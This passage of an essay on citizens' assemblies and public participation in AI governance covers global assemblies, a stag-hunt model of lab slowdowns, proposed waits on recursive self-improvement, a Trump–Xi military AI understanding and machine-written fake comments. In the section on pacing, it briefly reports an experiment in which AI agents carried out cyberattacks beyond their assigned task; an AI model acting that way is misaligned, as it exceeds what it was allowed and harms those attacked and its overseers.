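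Whether the gaps matter depends on how people use the results. They matter very little for estimating what the world's people would think after a good discussion, because ten million opinions hardly move a global average. A random sample of 100 usually gives a percentage that is right to within ten points, which is enough to detect a large majority. It also picks up concerns that cross borders. If three people in a hundred share a worry, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

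The gaps matter much more if the assembly is supposed to be a way in. A stateless person's trouble with identity checks may never come up if no member has had that trouble, and readers of the assembly's report will not be able to tell that anything is missing. Organisers can reserve seats, as they did for people in climate-vulnerable countries. For an assembly on AI, they would have to decide who is especially exposed. Data workers, people who live beside data centres and people who might lose their jobs to AI all have a good case. The old argument about who draws up the list would arise again, though it is easier to settle when only one seat in a hundred is at stake.

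### What came of the two assemblies

The first worldwide assembly, the Global Assembly, took place in 2021 around the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Its 100 members wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth, and anyone anywhere could run a community assembly with the same learning materials. António Guterres told participants that October that they were helping to send a loud and clear message, but the negotiators in Glasgow had no obligation to reply to the members.

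The 2026 assembly agreed 22 "Calls to Action", each with at least 85% support. Members wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of size or output. They also voted to protect forests and to phase down industrial animal farming. Support for the phase-down rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities.

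Rich Wilson, who reported these results for Democracy Without Borders, works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the bodies behind the assembly. He writes that nobody engineered the shift. That may well be true, but organisers chose the experts and the briefing materials, and people who spend 42 hours on a subject will be influenced by what they read. A second assembly on the same question, run by different organisers, would be a good test. If its members moved the same way, the shift would be much harder to attribute to the briefing.

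The organisers had better access to officials than in 2021. At COP30, the UN climate summit of November 2025, the Brazilian presidency launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect local assemblies with a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) promised ordinary citizens "a direct, formal role" in climate policy. But the launch took place at an Action Agenda event, in the part of the summit for voluntary projects, outside the negotiations. The presidency planned to invite the assembly to report back at the mid-year talks in Bonn and at the next summit, COP31, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*.

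COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without a final agreement. Governments rejected a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels, and they offered no replacement, according to Common Dreams' *'COP32 Must Not Repeat This Betrayal,' Campaigners Say After Failed Climate Summit*. The assembly wasn't to blame, but its members could influence the outcome only through governments, which failed to reach a decision.

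Other effects were smaller. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* records that the organisers showed the results to journalists, scientists and officials during London's climate week in June. One member, Anna Mbabazi, took the discussion home to her village in Uganda, where it might have a longer-lasting effect than the week in London.

### Plans for an assembly on AI

In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang's *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* made an early case for using lotteries to govern AI. Hélène Landemore, a theorist of government by lottery, also joined John Tasioulas in arguing that a worldwide citizens' assembly should replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board or sit beside them, but OpenAI did neither.

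In 2024 Iswe and Connected by Data, a British group that wants communities to have a say over how others use their data, put forward more practical plans, with five options. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. Organisers could hold an independent global assembly on AI, or a series of dialogues around the world. They could use technology to collect and combine the views of very large numbers of people. The cheapest option would be to add questions about AI to assemblies on other subjects.

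These options trade independence against influence. Citizens who review a summit declaration have officials waiting for their answer, but the hosts have already chosen the subject and governments may already have signed. An independent assembly could choose any question, but nobody would have to consider its answer.

The latest plan tries to avoid that choice. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, published for the UN Dialogue in July 2026, Davies and colleagues propose both many community assemblies and deliberation across borders. They would connect both to official forums through "docking points", which are places in a forum's work where leaders commit to hearing and considering what public deliberations have produced. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes the aim as a two-way dialogue, not just listening.

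Local groups already have some experience to build on. Alongside the white paper, Connected by Data published a case book of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI, according to its *tim weeknotes* (2026). In September, Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign for the plan, held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

Suppose forty data workers in Nairobi used the toolkit and agreed that companies should report what they pay the people who grade their models. A weak docking point would give them ten minutes at a side event. A strong one would put their proposal on the main session's programme and oblige the co-chairs to answer it in writing by a fixed date, all before governments agreed their text. The data workers would then have started a deliberation in something close to Bohman's sense. The white paper's words, "hear,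 consider and engage", could describe either version, so the campaigners have yet to win the most important part, the guarantees in the strong one.

In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data told the co-chairs that a successful Dialogue would create a mandate for public participation at later sessions. In September the co-chairs recorded only a call for stronger engagement with people outside government, which commits nobody. Switzerland, the host of the 2027 summit, may be a better prospect. The democracy section of its foreign ministry was a partner in the first workshop on the Citizens' Track, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

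Time is already short for a global assembly. The food assembly took about six months from the map lottery to the last session. An AI assembly that started in December 2026 on the same schedule would finish in June 2027, a month after the Dialogue's second session in New York. It could still be ready for the Swiss summit, depending on the summit's date. Community assemblies need much less preparation, and the data workers could probably finish theirs in a few weekends.

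### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a more ambitious use for an assembly. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, said that AI development should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that the three can't simply agree to do it. Each company worries about the others, and the United States and China worry about each other. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so each problem makes the other harder to solve.

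Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

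Invented scores make the difference clearer. These are one lab's scores, and its rival is in the same position:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down, this lab should too, because 4 is better than 3, but if the rival races, this lab should race as well. The choice therefore depends on how much the lab trusts its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If the 3 were a 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much the lab trusted its rival.

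Slowing down together is harder with more labs. Suppose ten labs are competing and each is 95% likely to keep its word. The chance that all nine of a lab's rivals keep theirs is 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%. That is just under two-thirds, so a sensible lab would race, even though every lab is trustworthy and would rather slow down.

The remedy is assurance. Landemore and Tang say this requires someone to verify what each lab is doing and a witness whom all sides find credible. Verification has started, with Anthropic and OpenAI promising independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. But the labs engage these evaluators and write the risk limits they check against, which won't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. That is the case for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

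The reasoning is sound if the players are in a stag hunt, but the reaction to the September call gives some reason to doubt that they are. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). His adviser David Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei wrote that labs in democratic countries could not slow down by more than America's lead over China, and that a wider lead would give more leverage for a later agreement.

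A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees little value in the stag. It may put 5 where the table of invented scores has 3, and then an honest witness tells it nothing useful. An assembly might still help, because a public that had watched ordinary people weigh the evidence might change its mind and press its government to take the danger seriously. That works slowly, and hardly at all where people can't press their government.

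The assembly would also have to be credible to both the American and Chinese governments. A purely random group of 100 would include about 17 people from China. American officials might suspect that those members couldn't speak freely at home, and Chinese officials might distrust an assembly that Western foundations had paid for.

Evaluators can measure what a model does, but measurement can't settle how much risk is acceptable, so an assembly is more useful for deciding that. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar role, in which an assembly could meet before any emergency to set the limits within which officials may act, and could judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. If an assembly's limits replaced the labs' own, the evaluators' reports would mean more to a rival.

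Of all the proposals, this one would give an assembly the most influence. A Bolivian patient who needs a medicine and a Dhaka shopkeeper who fears a catastrophe could argue face to face about the pace of AI, which they could not do in a treaty negotiation. But the question would still come from the labs and governments whose race created it, so a data worker selected for the assembly who wanted to discuss pay would be off topic.

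### Who picks the question?

The organisers of the food assembly chose its subject before the members first met. They wanted to support Brazil's climate presidency, and Brazil's role as a major food producer shaped the question. They asked "what changes, if any" the world should make, which left members free to refuse to put the burden on individual shoppers. But the members couldn't have decided that trade or migration was a more urgent problem than food.

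Bohman's complaint about consultation partly applies to citizens' assemblies. Unlike people who fill in a questionnaire, members of an assembly deliberate and write their own recommendations, but someone else picks the subject. The billions of people who don't get a seat can't use an ordinary assembly to start deliberation.

One reply is to make the assembly permanent, so that it can outlast the people who set it up. South Korea did this for climate policy. Its parliament passed the law for it on 12 March 2026 and the assembly opened in May, according to Segye Ilbo's *강금실 글로벌기후환경대사 “한국 기후시민회의, 세계 기후대응의 새 모델”* (2026), which describes it as the first of its kind at national level. The Korean assembly has a fixed subject. Belgium's small German-speaking community went further in 2019 with a standing council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, which chooses the subjects that other residents, also drawn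 by lot, deliberate on.

Petitions are the other reply. The Brussels committees already take subjects from petitions, though politicians then choose among the proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* sets out a plan for the United States in which a council of 100 people, chosen to represent the country, would select "constitutions" for AI models, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The pool of constitutions would come partly from the AI labs, and members of the public could add one of their own with 100,000 signatures. Outsiders could therefore propose an answer, but they could not change the question put to the council.

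An international AI forum could combine the Belgian models. Any 10,000 people in the world could propose a subject, and a council of 30 people drawn by lot would choose one proposal a year for a full assembly. The Kenyan union and the Philippine freelancers' group have 10,800 members between them, so they could reach the threshold if nearly everyone signed. Five million signatures would be far too many, because a successful petition would only win a discussion. The council would judge competing petitions better than government-appointed co-chairs, since its members would have no delegations to please.

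With such a trigger, an assembly would pass the first of the five tests for more people than any existing AI body that can act on what it hears. The forum would still have to promise an answer, and funders would have to pay for an assembly on a subject they might dislike.

### Deferring to a hundred strangers

Cristina Lafont would object even to a well-designed assembly if its recommendations had the force of decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that everyone else would then have to defer blindly to a few people. The public learns the result without hearing the evidence that changed the members' minds.

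The food assembly illustrates her point. The lottery was meant to select members whose views resembled those of the world's population. By the end, support for one position had moved by 29 points. The members still resembled everyone else in age, gender and education, but no longer in their views on meat. A livestock farmer in Argentina may learn that people like her voted to phase down industrial farming. She has little reason to agree, because she hasn't heard what they heard, and she can't vote them out.

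Defenders of assemblies reply that the members show what the farmer would think if she had their time and information. Perhaps they do, but she is entitled to find that out for herself. Landemore answers that a majority should approve the arrangement beforehand, and her more recent plans add referendums where possible. There is currently no way to do either for the whole world.

An easier reply is to give assemblies less power. If a recommendation only obliges the UN Dialogue to discuss a subject and publish its reasons, nobody has to defer to the assembly. The farmer can read the reasons and reject them. Lafont herself thinks such groups can properly be used to challenge decisions, warn the public about neglected issues, and start wider debates.

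But this runs into her other objection, made to Bohman in 2010, that starting a deliberation achieves little unless people have some influence over the decision. Outsiders would have to defer too much to an assembly with real power, but one without it may influence no one. The best available compromise seems to be to send the assembly's proposals to bodies that voters can punish, such as the European Parliament, and to give it a right to an answer from all other bodies. The farmer already lives with rules that diplomats and executives made, and she knows even less about their reasons than she would about an assembly's.

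The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* raises a different worry, that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and too little to publics that last. The food assembly finished in March, and its members have no standing to complain if governments ignore them next year. A data workers' union would still be there, which is a good reason to let lasting groups trigger assemblies and follow up on the results.

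### Starting closer to home

Just before the Paris summit of February 2025, Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz argued that assemblies on AI should start at the local and regional level rather than the global one, because deliberation there is more likely to lead to action. They were writing for DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies. Like the Citizens' Track, DemocracyNext favours lotteries and deliberation for governing AI, as *AI governance* makes clear, so the disagreement is about the level at which assemblies should be held.

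The best example on their side is from the summer of 1976, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, was arguing over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, they let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended a year earlier. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits these clear rules with attracting the city's biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and MIT there must have helped too.

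The board had influence because Harvard wanted to build in Cambridge and the city could stop it. The village beside the data centre is in a weaker position because its government has already promised planning permission to every site that passes the international committee's checks. A village assembly could advise on the wells but couldn't refuse the site.

Meeting locally doesn't guarantee a concrete result either. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 residents chosen by lot made 20 proposals on AI, drawing also on a survey of 734 people, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The proposals focus on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, much the same topics as the international declarations.

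Local assemblies suit decisions that a local authority controls, such as where to put a data centre or whether a school should use a chatbot. But no city can cap the size of a training run in another country. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a global assembly could bring millions of people into the debate over such limits. A hundred members can't do this alone, so it would need local assemblies as well. Campaigners are trying to connect the two through docking points. For the next year or so, local assemblies will be much easier to build than a global one.

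### Forums run by the AI companies

A company, Meta, has so far come closest to holding an international deliberation on AI. In 2022, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and others, it brought together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries for a forum on harassment in its virtual-reality platform. It held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants in those two discussed questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are and how long companies should keep data.

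Other companies have mostly asked for ideas or opinions. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to try out ways of collecting public views on AI. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week. Landemore gives these figures in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She advised OpenAI on its programme and says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support.

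The company that runs a forum controls its agenda. Meta's participants could say how a chatbot should treat its users, but Meta chose chatbots as the subject. If most of them had wanted Meta to stop building larger models, the company would have had no obligation to do so. After reports about Meta's internal guidelines for AI, Siu (2025) argued in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of people usually writes such rules behind closed doors, even at companies whose decisions affect millions. As associate director of the Stanford lab that worked with Meta, Siu knows how many decisions a forum can leave to the company.

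Landemore nevertheless thinks that AI companies should host a worldwide consultation, because they are the only organisations that could do it quickly. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach roughly a billion people a month. They could use their models to ask everyone what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and to produce a draft text within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. National assemblies could amend or replace it, and finally so could a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN.

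She acknowledges two problems. The users aren't a fair sample of humanity, though she answers that early democratic constitutions left out women and later generations corrected them. The models would also be summarising people's views, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in those countries, and that the models tended to compress the world's moral diversity.

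The slower stages of her plan are supposed to correct these faults, but an agreed draft is hard to change. Later participants would be amending a text that the labs' own models had written from answers to the labs' questions. People who are offline could not contribute at the first stage.

A month later, in the essay with Tang, Landemore wanted an assembly independent of the labs. The two proposals fit together only if someone other than the labs controls the questions from the start. A public body can do that while using a company's technology. According to Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, a California state agency runs Engaged California, an AI-assisted forum that is discussing how AI will affect work and society. Globally, the UN could control the list of questions and publish every answer, while the companies supplied the translation. Landemore's three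 questions are good ones, and the data worker could bring up her pay under any of them, provided that the model summarising her answer didn't merge it into a sentence about fairness.

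## Can a public route cope with speed, secrecy and faked support?

Even if a forum agreed to take up whatever affected people sent it, the model whose answers the data worker grades might be obsolete before the forum reached her petition. A lobby could also use a chatbot to submit a million fake petitions, making hers hard to find. Governments might settle the matter privately or refuse to let her take part.

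### Sixty days

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In November he proposed that the AI companies slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed training its next model by at least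 six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Public deliberation can sometimes move at that pace. In 2017 the South Korean government halted work on two partly built nuclear reactors and asked residents whether to finish them. A committee started on 24 July and reported on 20 October, 88 days later. By then 471 residents had studied the question for about a month, and 59.5% of them had voted to finish the reactors. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel the project, but he accepted the result.

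| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days |
| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | At least 6 weeks |
| Sessions of the 2026 food assembly | 56 days |
| Wait that Amodei suggests for a law | 60 to 90 days |
| South Korea's deliberation on the reactors | 88 days |
| The whole food assembly, from map lottery to last session | About 6 months |
| European Citizens' Initiative, from first signature to reply | Up to 18 months, plus checking |

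A national deliberation can therefore fit inside a 90-day wait, at least when nearly everyone speaks one language and the state can stop the work during the wait. The food assembly's sessions would fit into 60 days with four to spare, but only if someone had already recruited the members. Recruitment took the organisers about four months.

A standing panel would do that recruiting in advance. Three groups of 100 people, drawn by lot, could take turns on call, so that one was always ready when a company finished training a model. Officials would have four days to answer the panel with a 60-day wait and about a month with a 90-day wait, which is a good reason to prefer the longer one. But the companies would soon know who the members were and could court them for as long as they served. The panel would also spend its time on questions raised by companies' release schedules, so the data worker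 would still need a way to raise an issue with it.

AI tools can translate and sort contributions much faster than people can. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns against using that speed to rush, for example, 50,000 responses through a system in 48 hours to meet a government deadline. Officials would get a tidy report, but nobody would have had time to reconsider their views.

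An assembly could also save time by deliberating before the model exists. It could decide that no company may use a model to design its successor until outside evaluators have shown that people can still follow the work. The evaluators could then apply that rule within days. This suits dangers that people can foresee, but an assembly might well have missed others. For example, Amodei's September essay described an experiment in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The assembly's mandate would need a default for unforeseen dangers, such as a longer wait, and an end date so that people could revisit it.

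The remaining option is review after the fact. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for an impartial "second look" with published timelines, access for the reviewers, and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual decision. This would work well for a chatbot that misreads Swahili notes, because the company can withdraw or repair it. It would work badly for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. It would also come too late to prevent a large cyberattack.

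All of these devices depend on dates that outsiders can see. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run or will see the day it starts. The independent evaluators who are to work inside the labs could publish both dates. Otherwise, the public would have to take the company's word for when the 60 days began.

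Much of what affected people want to raise doesn't depend on how quickly new models come out. The villagers' wells will take years to run dry, and the data worker's rate per task will still be too low when the next model is released. Speed is a strong objection to holding a public vote on each new model, but a weak reason to deny people a right to put pay or groundwater on an agenda.

### Agreements without a text

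On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The first description would require a person to approve each target that a machine picks, while the second would let an officer approve the operation and leave the targets to the machine.

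The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

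The United States and China have already made AI commitments public. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House also listed the AI dialogue and incident channel in a fact sheet in September 2026. A government has good reason to hide how its weapons choose targets, because an enemy could exploit the details. But it can publish a rule and keep the systems secret, since the statement on nuclear weapons revealed no such details.

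Without a text, affected people have nothing to amend and cannot point to a breach, but they can ask for a text. Americans have some legal help. Since the 1970s, the Case–Zablocki Act has required the US government to send Congress the text of its international agreements and to put spoken ones in writing. Congress extended the law to some non-binding texts in 2022. Bessent's agreement may fall outside it, but members of Congress could still ask why. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to press for a text.

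People can also write the missing text themselves. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted a model treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Costa Rica circulated it at the UN. Twenty years later 122 states adopted a treaty banning them. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so the drafters influenced what governments discussed but not which countries have the weapons. For military AI, which is outside the UN Dialogue's mandate, a similar draft and one government willing to circulate it may be the most that outsiders can manage for now.

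Vetted panels could look at the secret parts, since ordinary people can keep secrets. In 2014 and 2015, a jury at the Old Bailey in London heard much of Erol Incedal's terrorism trial behind closed doors, and the judge forbade jurors to reveal what they had heard. But the state would probably do the vetting for a panel on military AI, and it might reject anyone with relatives in the rival country or without papers. Members also couldn't tell the public what they had learned, so the public would have to trust them as it now has to trust officials. A vetted panel could usefully confirm that a safeguard exists, but it is a poor way for people outside it to start deliberation.

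Governments risk less by disclosing information later, but the delay has to suit the subject. The United States automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, and by then few people will care how a 2026 model selected its targets. A forum could ask governments to publish the text of any AI agreement within a year, and its technical annexes once the systems are out of service.

### Himmelreich's objection

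Some critics doubt that AI needs more public participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that the case for involving more people in more decisions about AI is weak. He also argues that doing so duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that cause injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call for it.

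*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's argument that the grounds for public participation in AI are weak. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse judgments, so it needs a justification. That could be coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or a scheme of cooperation that draws people in. Himmelreich thinks AI meets none of these conditions. When a court uses an AI system, for example, the coercion comes from the court.

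Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it in so deeply that nobody can opt out. That stretches the word "coercion" a long way. A simpler reply is that international rules can coerce people even if AI systems don't. A training cap enforced through chip sales, for example, would limit the university in Nairobi. Himmelreich's own conditions seem to justify giving people a say in a rule like that.

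His point about duplication is strong for a Canadian, who has a regulator, a parliament and courts, but weak for a stateless person, who has no existing route to duplicate. The point about cost is harder to dismiss, though organisers can pay people who take part, as the food assembly did. A right to file a matter is also less of a burden than a duty to consult everyone, because people who have no complaint can ignore it.

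Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrators and executives who already decide, not to reduce democracy. Requiring the UN Dialogue's co-chairs to answer submissions by a fixed date would do this, so he could support much of what Bohman wants. Some advocates of participation partly agree with him. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), participation is not the best way to settle norms that democratic institutions and laws should settle. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues concede less in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), where they describe eight sceptical arguments as plausible misconceptions.

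### Can ordinary people judge technical questions?

The usual answer to worries about expertise is to divide decisions between the public and experts. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that residents decide an AI system's aims and the risks they will accept, while experts choose the technical settings within those limits. As the training cap showed, this division is hard to maintain in practice.

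The limited evidence on lay judgment is encouraging. In the reactor case, residents took a more careful position than a simple yes or no. They chose to finish construction but also voted, by a smaller majority, for the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in England for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each had 18 members, who met for five days and questioned expert witnesses. The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation, and decided how much accuracy they would give up for a system whose decisions could be explained. They mostly preferred accuracy for the medical uses, but valued an explanation at least as much for jobs and criminal justice. The jurors saw that one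 rule would not suit every case, though they could not have built any of the systems.

Leaving the question to educated people would not make the answer neutral. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and asked them to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. The survey involved no deliberation, but it suggests that a committee drawn from those jobs would bring its own view of how much risk is worth taking.

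None of this shows how a lay panel would handle the risk of catastrophe, about which specialists disagree widely. A panel could decide what to do while they disagree, as governments must, but it can't settle which of them is right.

### Invented supporters

The best-documented case of faked support comes from the United States. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had spent $4.2 million to produce 8.5 million of them, about 50 cents each, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to send more than 7 million under invented names.

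Language models can write fake comments without the repetition that used to give them away. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance programme, Medicaid. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal website received on the proposal. Volunteers trying to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew his comments. In 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances in southern California had come through an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the air-quality agency contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it.

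A flood of machine-written submissions does little harm to a forum that weighs arguments, because repeating an argument adds nothing new. But someone has to notice the repetition. Weinberg warns that automatic summaries tend to drop uncommon views, so a flood could also push a small group's genuine complaint out of the report. The problem is more serious for a forum that counts signatures, because each fake name counts as much as a real one.

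Identity documents would solve the problem of faked support for people who have them. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A passport check on a petition would exclude them, much like the document rule at the UN Dialogue.

Some companies offer to check people's bodies instead of their identity documents. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans a person's irises to confirm that they have not signed up before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it. In 2023, free cryptocurrency drew large crowds to queue for scans in Nairobi until the Kenyan government suspended the scheme. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the data. Because of the company's tie to the head of an AI company, its scans would be an odd way to admit people to a forum on AI rules.

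Checking a sample takes less work, and election officials in California do this with petitions. Suppose a petition needs 10,000 signatures and arrives with 12,000. An independent office picks 300 at random, tries to reach each person, and finds that 270 are real people who meant to sign. That is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so probably at least about 10,390 of the signatures are genuine and the petition passes. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 75 hours. A union or a community host, like those that recruited for the food assembly, could vouch for signatories without papers or a phone. The host could invent people too, so the office should visit some of the people it vouches for.

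If the list of names leaked, the data workers' employers would know whom to drop. The office should therefore keep the names from governments and companies, as the World Bank's Inspection Panel does for complainants who ask. This makes fraud harder for outsiders to detect, but that seems acceptable when a successful petition leads only to a discussion.

### Why would governments agree?

Governments have reasons to refuse an outside right of initiative. It would let foreigners raise subjects that embarrass them, and frontier AI affects their security. Trump rejects international control of AI outright. China's state-run Global Times complained that Amodei's September proposal would "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That objection concerns the terms on which China takes part,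 and leaves more room for agreement than Trump's position.

The US and Chinese governments are not under much pressure at home to accept international rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety over innovation.

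When governments have accepted outside initiative, someone usually had leverage over them. In 1993 the World Bank needed a new American contribution to its fund for the poorest countries. Barney Frank, the Massachusetts congressman, chaired the House subcommittee that had to authorise it, and made clear that the money depended on an independent body for complaints. The Bank's board created the Inspection Panel that September. The campaigners against the Narmada dams had needed an ally like Frank, who could withhold money. If governments ever make the Paris Call's principles a condition of selling AI in their markets, as Macron wants, a legislature could ask for a complaints procedure in return for its vote.

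Governments have also agreed more readily when they could join late. In 2002, the Aarhus Convention's members adopted a procedure for public complaints that let any member opt out for up to four years. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, each state at first chose whether individuals could bring cases against it. Britain ratified the convention in 1951 but did not allow individual complaints until 1966, and France ratified in 1974 but did not allow them until 1981. The right became compulsory for every member only in 1998. By then, the states that had accepted it voluntarily had shown the others that it was tolerable.

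Fifteen years is a long time to wait for the governments that host most of the AI companies. Governments have acted faster when they were afraid. In 1919, with revolution in Russia and strikes across Europe, they took a few months to found the International Labour Organization and give half of its votes to employers and workers. A serious AI accident might frighten governments in the same way, but people who want a say in the rules would do better to draft a procedure before then.

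## Does unequal AI capability put some democracies under the power of others?

If Canada's hospitals and banks run on models from another country, that country's government can order the companies to stop supplying them. Canadians can vote out their own government, and their parliament can pass an AI law, but neither helps much in that case. In June 2026 the United States gave such an order. Many of the people it cut off live in old and stable democracies, and none of them had a vote on it.

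### What it means for one people to dominate another

Bohman took the idea of domination from Philip Pettit, who first worked it out for individuals and then applied it to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). Pettit wanted every people to have a state that represents it and is free from domination by other states, private bodies such as multinational companies, and international organisations. He cares about peoples rather than governments, so a state's freedom matters mainly when the state represents its people.

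Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue in *What Is a Free State?* (2016) that globalisation has made this freedom harder to keep. A state may have no foreign ruler and still be unable to do what its citizens want, because companies and investors can play it off against its neighbours. They think states may need common institutions to stay free.

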